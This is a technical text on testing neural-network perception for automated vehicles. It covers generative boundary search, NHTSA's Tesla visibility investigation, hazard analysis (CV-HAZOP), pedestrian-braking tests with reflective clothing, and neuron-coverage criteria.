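The result for roads depends on how the researchers defined validity. Old streets and mountain roads can have tighter bends than current guidelines recommend, and a car sold to the public will have to drive on them. The simulations also used only flat, dry, empty roads on a clear day. The 99% figure therefore supports a claim only about bends in good weather, and the boundary might be elsewhere in fog or at dusk.

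### Searching with an image generator

DeepJanus needs adjustable points that describe the input, and nobody has a practical set of them for an ordinary street photograph. Later methods instead use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A small step in the latent space, the space of all such vectors, can change an object's pose, style or colour instead of adding noise to the pixels.

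Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use a generator called StyleGAN, which divides the vector into layers. The early layers mostly control shape, later ones control texture, and the last ones control colour. Their program, Mimicry, proceeds in five steps:

1. Generate an image that the classifier under test recognises correctly, such as a car.
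2. Note the class that the classifier considers second most likely, such as "truck".
3. Generate an image of that second class.
4. Mix the two latent vectors layer by layer, so that the new image might have the shape of the car and the colour of the truck.
5. Adjust the mixture until the classifier finds both classes almost equally likely.

Mimicry guides the last step by dividing the difference between the two confidences by their sum. A value near 0 means the input is close to the boundary. For example, confidences of 0.60 and 0.30 give 0.33, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. Each search may run the classifier up to 15,000 times.

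About 20 people per dataset then looked at some of the images and selected every class they recognised. The table shows how often they recognised no class in the images from Mimicry, DeepJanus and Sinvad, an earlier program that adds random noise to latent vectors. The last column shows how often they recognised one of the two classes that Mimicry had mixed.

| Images | Invalid, Mimicry | Invalid, Sinvad | Invalid, DeepJanus | Either class recognised, Mimicry |
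|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5% | 21.0% | 17.0% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 5.6% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 69.7% |
| House numbers | 13.5% | 32.7% | 21.0% | 56.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.7% | 41.1% | Not applicable | 55.9% |
| Larger photographs of animals (ImageNet) | 28.9% | 29.3% | Not applicable | 25.2% |

Mimicry produced fewer invalid images than the other programs, except on the larger photographs, where it did no better than Sinvad. Even those photographs are only 128 pixels wide and show a single animal each, so street scenes would probably be harder.

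The last column matters more to a tester than the share of invalid images, because an image counts as valid if people see any class in it, even one unrelated to the test. On the larger photographs, people saw the original class in only 18.8% of cases. If a picture no longer looks like a hen, a network that stops classifying it as a hen has made no mistake. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore requires a failure to meet three separate criteria: the image is valid, it keeps its original label, and the network misclassifies it.

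More recent work improves the search but does not settle this question. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, compared mixing latent vectors with varying them at random within limits. Mixing exposed more faults and produced more varied and more valid images, again in experiments on digits, clothing and small photographs. Their mixing method also finds the boundary by repeatedly halving a range. Halving is less of a problem here than in a haze test, because the search can use any point where the network's answer changes, and nobody concludes that the network is safe up to that point.

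Mixing classes is of limited use for traffic signs, because a sign halfway between "stop" and "no entry" has no correct label. Developers would learn more by varying features within one class, such as how faded or tilted a stop sign is, to find the point at which the detector stops detecting it. People could still agree on what these images show.

### Does a decision boundary matter on the road?

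Critics can object that we learn little about the risk of an accident from a network's decision boundary, especially if the search for it changes pixels directly. Riccio and Tonella point out that changing pixels may produce images that are unlikely or even impossible in practice. For example, a camera will probably never record the exact noise pattern that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

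Their comparison with DLFuzz, a program that alters pixels, supports this objection. They measured how far the failing digits lay from a standard printed digit, on the assumption that a better classifier should tolerate larger changes:

| Program | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, which changes the strokes | 10.60 | 10.33 |
| DLFuzz, which changes the pixels | 9.89 | 9.98 |

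With DeepJanus, the better classifier had the larger distance. The difference was under 3% but too consistent to be chance. With DLFuzz, the pixel boundary did not distinguish the better classifier from the worse one, even though the worse one made nearly 18 times as many errors on the ordinary test set.

Paterson and colleagues found a similar mismatch for individual traffic signs. For one image, two networks tolerated the same tiny change to every pixel, but one tolerated haze up to a level of 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. For another image, the network that tolerated less pixel noise tolerated more haze, so a developer has to test haze directly rather than infer haze tolerance from pixel-noise tolerance.

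A changed answer in one frame may also have no effect on the car. In the stop-sign example, if the system misses the sign for a single frame, the car travels only 1.5 metres before the next one. Riccio and Tonella could not use DLFuzz on their steering system because the tool alters single recorded images, whereas a car leaves its lane through a sequence of steering errors, each of which changes what the camera records next.

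The objection is much weaker when the search changes something physical, such as the radius of a bend, which engineers can compare with the roads in the ODD. Pixel changes still matter for security, since an attacker might produce a pattern that would never occur naturally. But neither kind of search shows how often a car will meet the failing inputs, so a developer who finds a boundary at a certain bend radius or haze level still needs traffic and weather data to estimate the risk.

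### Noticing that visibility has degraded

Once developers know that a detector becomes unreliable in dense fog, they can exclude dense fog from the ODD. The car must then detect when it enters dense fog. Practitioners told Habibullah and colleagues that detecting an exit from the ODD is difficult because developers have to specify what the system should detect, how, and how accurately.

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the investigation on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its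 view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In some further crashes, identified through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has developed an update to the software that detects degraded visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused such crashes to be under-reported. The figures don't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because they don't count the drives on which it worked.

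In the next stage, NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether FSD detects degradation early enough for the driver to respond. The news site Electrek reports in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that this stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall. NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged.

Because the alert must come "early enough", its boundary differs from the detector's performance limit. Suppose a detector works down to a visibility of 100 metres, and the car enters fog in which visibility falls by 15 metres every second. The driver needs four seconds to take over, during which visibility drops by 60 metres, so the alert must sound when visibility is 160 metres. If the software takes another second to recognise the fog, it has to start reacting at 175 metres. Testing the alert at 99, 100 and 101 metres would therefore miss its boundary.

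A test case for the alert is therefore a sequence of images. It passes if the alert sounds before visibility falls below 160 metres. Sequences with thin mist, or in which visibility never drops below 250 metres, should pass only if the system stays silent, because drivers tend to ignore a warning that sounds too often. The tester also has to vary how quickly the fog thickens. If visibility falls by 30 metres per second, the alert must sound at 220 metres.

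Sometimes a car loses visibility too quickly to alert the driver in time. A car that leaves a tunnel facing a low sun may lose most of its view within a fraction of a second. The driver still needs four seconds, so the system would have to predict the glare from the map and the position of the sun, slow down beforehand, or use a sensor that the sun does not dazzle.

Simple image checks catch only some unsuitable images. When the code in front of the network rejects an image as too dark or too noisy, it could also put the vehicle into a safe state, as Hawkins suggests. But a foggy image can be bright and smooth, so it would pass both checks. The detector's output can't be used to identify such an image either, because the list of pedestrians would be empty whether the street was empty or the fog had hidden everyone.

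NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for measurements that would locate these boundaries. It requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must supply details such as the visibility range or fog density. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver.

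Another of its questions is which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Excluding such a condition from the ODD offers little protection, because the car will keep driving when the condition occurs.

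## Can error guessing be made systematic?

Error guessing is the classical technique for thinking of conditions to test, such as whether a car recognises blowing dust or a low sun. It matters more for a perception component than for ordinary code because the other three techniques start from a specification. The requirement *Detect all pedestrians within ten metres* does not mention dark coats, so a tester could analyse it thoroughly and never test one. A tester who knows that cameras have missed people in dark coats will include that test.

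Error guessing depends on a list of known failures. For the collision warning, the list contained programming mistakes, such as forgetting to handle a missing reading. A network's failures come largely from its training data and from the physics of light and sensors, so testers need a different list.

Wan and Wang's experiment suggests that a list of known failures is worth building, because knowing how some models had failed helped to find failures in another.

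### Where the guesses come from

The triggering conditions that developers list under ISO 21448 are an obvious source of error guesses. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list 14 reasons why a network might have a weakness in the first place, in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. In one of their examples, the training data lacks a particular sign that tells drivers to stop. A tester would show the network that sign and also check what the car does, because mistaking the sign for another that requires stopping does no harm.

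Pavlitska and colleagues derive tests from five known limitations of neural networks, and some of these tests have little to do with difficult images. For example, networks need a lot of computing power, so an output may arrive too late for the car to brake. The researchers suggest that an attacker could slow perception with rapid scene changes, such as flickering lights. A test for this would measure the delay as well as the position of the bounding box.

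A corner-case taxonomy sorts rare situations by where the difficulty arises. It might separate problems in the pixels (a blinding reflection), in one object (a person in a carnival costume), in the arrangement of a scene (a sofa on a motorway) and in how the scene changes over time (a child who turns back for a ball). If a category is empty, the tester knows to look for examples but still has to find them.

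Field incidents supply examples directly. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers collect a network's errors from vehicles in use, correct the labels, retrain the network and redeploy it. They report that Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator. However, this source only includes errors that somebody or something notices. If a detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement and the car drives past without incident, the developers may never see that frame.

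### Guide words for computer vision

Safety engineers use a more orderly form of guessing called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). Experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". In a chemical plant, combining the parameter "flow" with "reverse" would lead them to ask what happens if liquid runs backwards through a pipe.

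Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision in 2015:

1. They modelled how information travels from a scene to the output of a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects and reaches a camera, which passes data to the program.
2. They divided this model into seven parts and chose 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a light source or the particles in the air.
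3. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP, and ten concern space and time, such as "close" or "faster".
4. For each of the 884 combinations, they asked what it could mean, what would follow, and how that could harm the program's performance.

At least three authors analysed each part, then compared and discussed their findings. The analysis took a year. It produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. Applying "close" to a reflecting object, for instance, led to the hazard that a program mistakes a mirrored scene for a real one. The list had grown to more than 1,000 entries by 2023, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues adapt the method to whole systems with learned components.

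### From "less" to a test case

Suppose the parameter is the contrast between a pedestrian and the background, and the guide word is "less". The two then differ less in brightness than expected, and the hazard is that the detector misses the pedestrian. A test case would also need an input, conditions and a pass criterion.

The first scene that comes to mind is a person in black on a dark night, but a short calculation leads to a better one. The light that headlights throw on an object falls with the square of the distance. Assume that a coat reflects 5% of the light that reaches it, that a hedge 30 metres behind the pedestrian reflects 20%, and that the headlights shine evenly on both:

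| Car to pedestrian | Car to hedge | Brightness of coat | Brightness of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 90 m | 5 | 8.9 |
| 30 m | 60 m | 5 | 5.0 |
| 18 m | 48 m | 5 | 2.8 |

The scale is relative, with the coat fixed at 5 in each row. From far away, the pedestrian is a dark shape against a lighter hedge. At 30 metres, the coat and the hedge are equally bright and the outline vanishes. Closer in, the pedestrian is brighter than the hedge.

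At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, and it covers nearly 6 more if the system takes half a second to react. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian at 18 metres or earlier. This gives a complete test case:

- **Input:** an adult dummy in a coat that reflects 5% of the light crosses the road at walking speed, 30 metres in front of a backdrop that reflects 20%.
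- **Conditions:** the car approaches at 40 km/h with low beams on an unlit road.
- **Pass criterion:** the detector reports a pedestrian in the right place by the time the car is 18 metres away, and keeps reporting one.

The tester should repeat the run with a coat that reflects 40%. If the detector passes only with the lighter coat, low contrast is the likely cause of the failure. A faster run is also worthwhile, because at 60 km/h the deadline moves out to 36 metres, where the dark coat differs from the hedge by only 16%. Real headlights do not shine evenly, so the tester should measure the contrast in the camera images instead of relying on the calculation.

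### Do the listed hazards lower performance?

To try out their list, Zendel and colleagues applied it to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged that 552 did not apply, that 106 could not be assessed from existing images alone, and that 289 were relevant. Then they looked for the relevant hazards in three widely used datasets:

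| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the road dataset contained only about a quarter of the hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects that involve several light sources, the medium or the sensor.

The experts outlined the hazards in the images, and the researchers ran six stereo programs on the images. For every program and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in the whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rates as the whole images, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference.

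This is good evidence that experts can recognise difficult parts of an image, but weaker evidence for the guide words, because there was no comparison group of experts working without them. The results also leave out some of the hardest places, because KITTI's reference distances come from a laser scanner, which is itself less reliable with reflections and very dark surfaces. These distances cover 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% inside the outlines.

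Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, extended the study to five datasets and nine programs, and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. For driving networks, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, in *WildDash*, built a test set from a similar risk analysis and recorded which hazards each image contains. The WildDash benchmark calculates the effect of each hazard on a network's score as

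impact = min(*low*, *high*) / max(*none*, *low*) − 1,

where *none*, *low* and *high* are the scores on images with none, a little or a lot of the hazard. Scores of 40%, 36% and 30% give an impact of −25%. For three segmentation networks, the impact of underexposure was between −20% and −28%, and that of windscreen effects between −33% and −39%.

The formula is biased towards finding harm, because it divides the lower of two scores by the higher of two others and the benchmark sets any positive result to zero. If a hazard had no effect and the three scores came out as 40%, 41% and 39% by chance, the formula would still give an impact of −5%. Small impacts are therefore weak evidence of harm. An impact of −20% is harder to attribute to chance, though underexposed images may also be difficult for other reasons, such as headlight glare at night.

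### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US research body funded by insurers. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of automatic braking in three cars from the 2023 model year. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road at night as each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h). The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that the US government recommends.

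The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The other two cars slowed by these average amounts with their low beams on:

| Clothing | Honda CR-V: unlit / 10 lux / 20 lux | Mazda CX-5: unlit / 10 lux / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

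Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, report collision rates of 84% for the Honda, 88% for the Mazda and 2% for the Subaru. The Subaru's single collision made up 2% of its runs, so each car must have made about 50 runs, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light. Some of the smaller differences in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the row of zeros for reflective strips is much harder to attribute to chance.

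Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the cause. Kidd told IIHS that moving strips help drivers recognise a walking person but probably confused the cars' sensors. The study suggests that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle. It measured braking, so it cannot show whether the detector missed the dummy or the software did not act on a correct detection.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American Automobile Association, reports a similar experiment with four newer cars. Here the dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the kind that road workers and emergency crews wear. Each car made five runs per condition. At night, the cars avoided the dummy this often:

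| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The Accord's result is not apparent from the total. With the high-visibility clothes, the Accord neither warned the driver nor braked in any of the five night-time runs, although it had avoided the dummy in all ten daytime runs. With so few runs, there would be a 22% chance that both of the Accord's night-time successes came with ordinary clothes even if the clothing made no difference. The IIHS results for another Honda make the effect more believable, but the Malibu's improvement could easily be luck.

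A tester could have guessed that reflective clothing needed a test. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) quotes official advice from New York State to add reflective material when walking at night, so pedestrians in such clothing are hardly unusual. Applying the guide word "more" to how much light clothing reflects also gives the jacket, and applying "part of" to the visible body gives the strips. The 2015 list had an entry for objects with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose glare could distort object recognition. This describes reflective strips on black clothes quite well.

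It was still one of 947 entries, and the list didn't mark it as more urgent than the others. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wore black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned IIHS's "advanced" rating for night-time performance, so a manufacturer that relied on the rating would have had no reason to suspect that the strips were a problem.

### Classes of defects

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow another method from ordinary software. In defect-based testing, engineers name a class of recurring defects, such as division by zero, and derive the inputs that would expose it. For a learned component, a class might be "conditions within the ODD that are missing from the data". Their process has four steps:

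1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the class of defects it addresses.
2. Measure the test data, and add new data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Run the network on the new data. If performance drops, the data has exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat the process with another measure.

They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and found that the test images contained no snow. Adding artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.33% to 32.6%. On a second network, which marks railway tracks, artificial fog reduced the mean intersection over union from 58% to 44%. The railway images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but fog was not among the labels, so nobody could tell from the coverage figure that fog was missing until someone thought to include it.

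The third step is risky because it treats any drop in performance as a sign of good test data. Random noise reduced the railway network's score from 58% to about 5%, but this matters for safety only if a working camera could produce such noise. Sahu and Carlan want testers to check whether artificially created attacks could occur in the ODD. The same check should apply to snow, fog and noise. Otherwise, a tester could satisfy the third step by ruining the images.

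### Guesses made by machines

With a simulator, a program can do part of the guessing. In falsification, the program searches for a situation in which the car violates a requirement. It converts the requirement into a number that is positive if the car meets it, negative if the car violates it, and close to zero in borderline cases. For the requirement never to hit a pedestrian, the number could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run. If the first run leaves a gap of 2 metres and a slightly faster pedestrian reduces it to 1.4, the program continues from the second run.

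Tuncali and colleagues used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. In one simulation, the detector failed to find a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it in time, so the run would have passed a test that checked only for crashes. The search then kept the vehicles' colours and models and varied their positions and speeds until the same weakness led to a rear-end collision.

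However, the search covered only the street, the 16 conditions and the values that the researchers had chosen. The pedestrian's clothes could be only red, green, blue, white or black, so the search could not have revealed a problem with reflective strips. To include strips, the developers would have to add them as an option and simulate how they reflect light from the headlights.

Generative models can go beyond a fixed list, as *SeFaR* did with teal cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by 2026, video generation models such as Nvidia's Cosmos had become important tools for simulating how a traffic scene might develop and spotting hazards in advance. But generated scenes can be wrong, as in the traffic-light test of *RBT4DNN*.

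Language models could also do the laborious part of a HAZOP. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) investigates this for a portable drinking-water system. A street is harder to analyse because no plan shows all its parts. Still, a language model could draft an answer for all 884 combinations in the vision analysis far faster than the year the experts needed. It would probably reproduce the published hazards well, so the more interesting test is how many valid new ones it finds.

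None of these studies gave experts and programs the same detector, number of runs and definition of failure, as a fair comparison would require. Their results suggest a division of labour: people named conditions such as glare on shiny objects long before the clothing tests, while programs were better at finding the particular colours, speeds and positions that cause a failure.

### What the list leaves out

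The glare and airborne dust in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving were easy to guess. The 2015 vision checklist covered particles in the air and overexposure from an unexpectedly strong light source. Tesla may well have tested for both, but a correct guess does not help if the test is too easy or the developers do not fix the weakness it reveals.

Other failures are hard to guess because their cause does not exist yet, as was once true of electric scooters. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems in the field for new risks.

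The results also depend on who does the guessing, but comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing. Suppose one analyst finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so they probably found about half of all hazards. That puts the total at about 100, of which the two analysts found 80 and missed 20. The estimate is too low if both overlook the same hazards, which is likely if they trained in the same company. Someone from a road-maintenance crew might therefore be a better second analyst than another vision engineer.

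A list of known hazards also loses value as a test once developers work towards it. According to IIHS, carmakers have been improving their systems at night because its ratings now emphasise night-time performance. In AAA's night-time tests, the cars avoided the dummy in none of 16 runs in 2019 and in 12 of 20 in 2025. The Accord's runs with high-visibility clothes suggest that this progress may not extend to clothing outside the standard test. Developers should therefore keep some of their guessed cases out of the training data and vary the others from one version to the next.

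Even a good collection of hard cases gives no failure rate for normal driving. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the IIHS runs, but it would not hit 84% of the pedestrians it meets at night, because most of them do not wear reflective strips and most drivers brake. IIHS found that such braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. A detector could also pass every test with fog, glare and reflective jackets and still miss one person in 500 in ordinary clothes on a clear afternoon, and only a large random sample of ordinary driving would show it.

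## Can coverage of a network's internals show that testing is complete?

None of the techniques so far shows what they all miss. For ordinary code, testers look for such gaps by recording which parts of the program ran during the tests and examining the parts that didn't. Structural coverage is the share of the program that ran.

Salay and Czarnecki count three such measures for unit tests in ISO 26262 and two for integration tests. The three for unit tests are statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the collision warning first sets its output to "silence". It returns "unavailable" if the speed or distance is out of range, and changes the output to "warning" if *d* ≤ 3*v*. Full coverage then takes these tests:

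| Measure | What the tests must achieve | Smallest set of tests (*v*, *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs | (20, 40), (20, 250) |
| Branch coverage | Every decision comes out both ways | The same two and (20, 100) |
| MC/DC | Every single condition changes a decision on its own | The same three and (2, 40), (80, 40), (20, 0) |

Suppose a programmer adds a line for a demonstration that suppresses the warning at exactly 77 metres, then forgets to delete it. None of the two dozen tests from the first section uses that distance, so they all pass. But the tests never run that line, and a tester who notices this will ask why it is there. Either a requirement or a test is missing, or the line should be deleted.

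A high percentage does not show that the code is right. The six tests in the last row reach 100% on all three measures, but they are the same six that missed the mistyped 2*v* in the first section.

### From lines of code to neurons

This check reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because the program does nearly the same arithmetic for every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, three of which steer a car using camera images. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the lines for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. The equivalent of the forgotten line would be in a network's learned parameters, and even a photograph of a blank wall runs the code that uses them.

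Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and, in many networks, outputs zero if the sum is negative. Neuron coverage is

coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test image) / (all neurons),

where the tester chooses the threshold *t*. Here are invented outputs, scaled to between 0 and 1, for a network with five neurons:

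| Neuron | Pedestrian by day | Empty road at night | Cyclist in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image covers neurons 1 and 4, the second adds none, and the third adds neuron 2, so coverage is 60%. With a threshold of 0.25, coverage is 80%, and the third image, rather than the second, adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.75, coverage is 20%. The threshold therefore affects both the percentage and which image looks superfluous. None of these figures depends on whether the detector found the cyclist.

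A programmer can read an unreached line of code and work out which input would reach it, but a tester cannot readily work out from neuron 5's parameters what would activate it. The neuron might respond to horse-drawn carriages, which the test set lacks, or to nothing at all.

Pei and colleagues argued that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Their program also generated test images for which similar networks gave different outputs. Adding neuron coverage to the program's goals made the images more varied, but the program found 10 to 14% fewer differences between the networks' outputs.

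### Finer measures

Later measures use more information from each neuron's output. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines several of them. For *k*-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into *k* equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If neuron 1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 4, its test outputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 reach two of the four sections. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the range seen in training.

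MC/DC also has a counterpart, sign-sign coverage, which *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes. To cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, the tests must show that changing the sign of the first neuron alone changes the sign of the second. There are a million such pairs between two layers of 1,000 neurons.

Surprise adequacy measures how much an input differs from the training data. The tester records the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer and calculates how far they are from the outputs for training images. For example, if a layer has two neurons, and a test image produces outputs (0.9, 0.1) while the nearest training image produces (0.6, 0.5), the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Another version estimates how likely the test image's outputs are, given those seen in training. To turn distances into surprise coverage,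 the tester divides a range, such as 0 to 2, into equal intervals and counts how many contain at least one test. The range has an upper limit because a good test should be unfamiliar to the network but still resemble a real input.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) was an early challenge to studies that credited high coverage with finding faults. The test generators in those studies also searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The paper argues that this search was the more likely reason the generators found faults.

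In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately varied coverage. They used eight networks, two of which steer a car, and sets of 100 images. Two standard attack programs altered the pixels to make each network fail. The researchers gave these programs a second goal, to spread activity across more neurons, and varied the weight given to this goal from zero to 100,000. For each of the 2,095 resulting test sets, they compared neuron coverage with the share of images on which the network failed.

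Across the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, the correlation was strongly positive (at least 0.7) in two and negative in 33. For the two steering networks, it ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the networks' predictions more lopsided. In one example, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of all ten digits and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were "8", a digit that tends to activate many neurons.

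The study's design makes a negative result more likely, though. A program given a second goal usually achieves less of the first, and the average failure rate fell from 65% without the coverage goal to 35% when that goal had its highest weight. The result is a good reason not to generate images by maximising coverage. It is weaker evidence for a tester who wants to know whether a set of recorded street scenes with higher coverage is better than one with lower coverage. The researchers do not call neuron coverage useless.

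They also argue from a hypothetical network in which one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single image containing both would cover both neurons, so a tester could reach full coverage without showing the network a stop sign on an empty road. Real neurons are harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars.

Yan and colleagues instead retrained networks on the generated images. Across eight networks and three datasets, higher coverage did not consistently make networks more resistant to adversarial examples. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and found mostly weak links between coverage and either errors or robustness. Surprise coverage did better. In one comparison of equal-sized test sets, it rose with the share of adversarial examples, while measures based on single neurons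 did not.

Little of this evidence comes from driving. Of the 89 papers, 64 used handwritten digits and nine used the Udacity driving data, which Harel-Canada's team also used for its steering networks.

### The defenders' replies

One reply is that the early measures were too crude. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser et al., 2020) uses the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions to judge how varied a test set is in meaning. Yuan et al. (2023) proposed neural coverage, which has no threshold and measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. It outperformed the older measures in their experiments.

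Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that neural coverage can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two images. Yuan's group had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

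Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend the idea of coverage. They argue that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults, because a test set of only rare cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This is a fair point, so a low correlation with failures does not by itself refute a coverage measure. But the tester still needs some reason to believe that an uncovered neuron matters.

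Kim and colleagues want researchers to compare coverage measures by how they respond to many kinds of fault, not only adversarial examples. Because no comprehensive collection of real faults exists, they suggest mutation testing, in which researchers deliberately add mistakes to copies of a network and count how many of the faulty copies the tests detect. Guo and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment, mutation testing responded more strongly to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy did.

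The most recent experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied seven coverage measures to five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures responded to almost any new input, whether or not the model handled it correctly. They were better at indicating variety, since coverage rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the number of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the yield of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

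These were text models, so the figures may differ for models that process camera images. The comparison with noise would be easy to repeat on street scenes, and a developer should repeat it before relying on a coverage measure.

### Choosing which images to label

A more modest use of model-internal measures is to decide which recordings people should label. Each box took nearly four minutes in the KITTI relabelling, and at that rate 2,000 pedestrians take about 130 hours. That time is better used on the frames where the detector is most likely to be wrong.

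One simple measure, DeepGini, uses only the network's confidence in each possible answer:

uncertainty = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²,

where *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*. For a cropped image that a classifier calls "pedestrian" with 98% confidence and "not a pedestrian" with 2%, the result is 0.04. For 55% and 45%, it is 0.50, so the second image goes to the annotators first.

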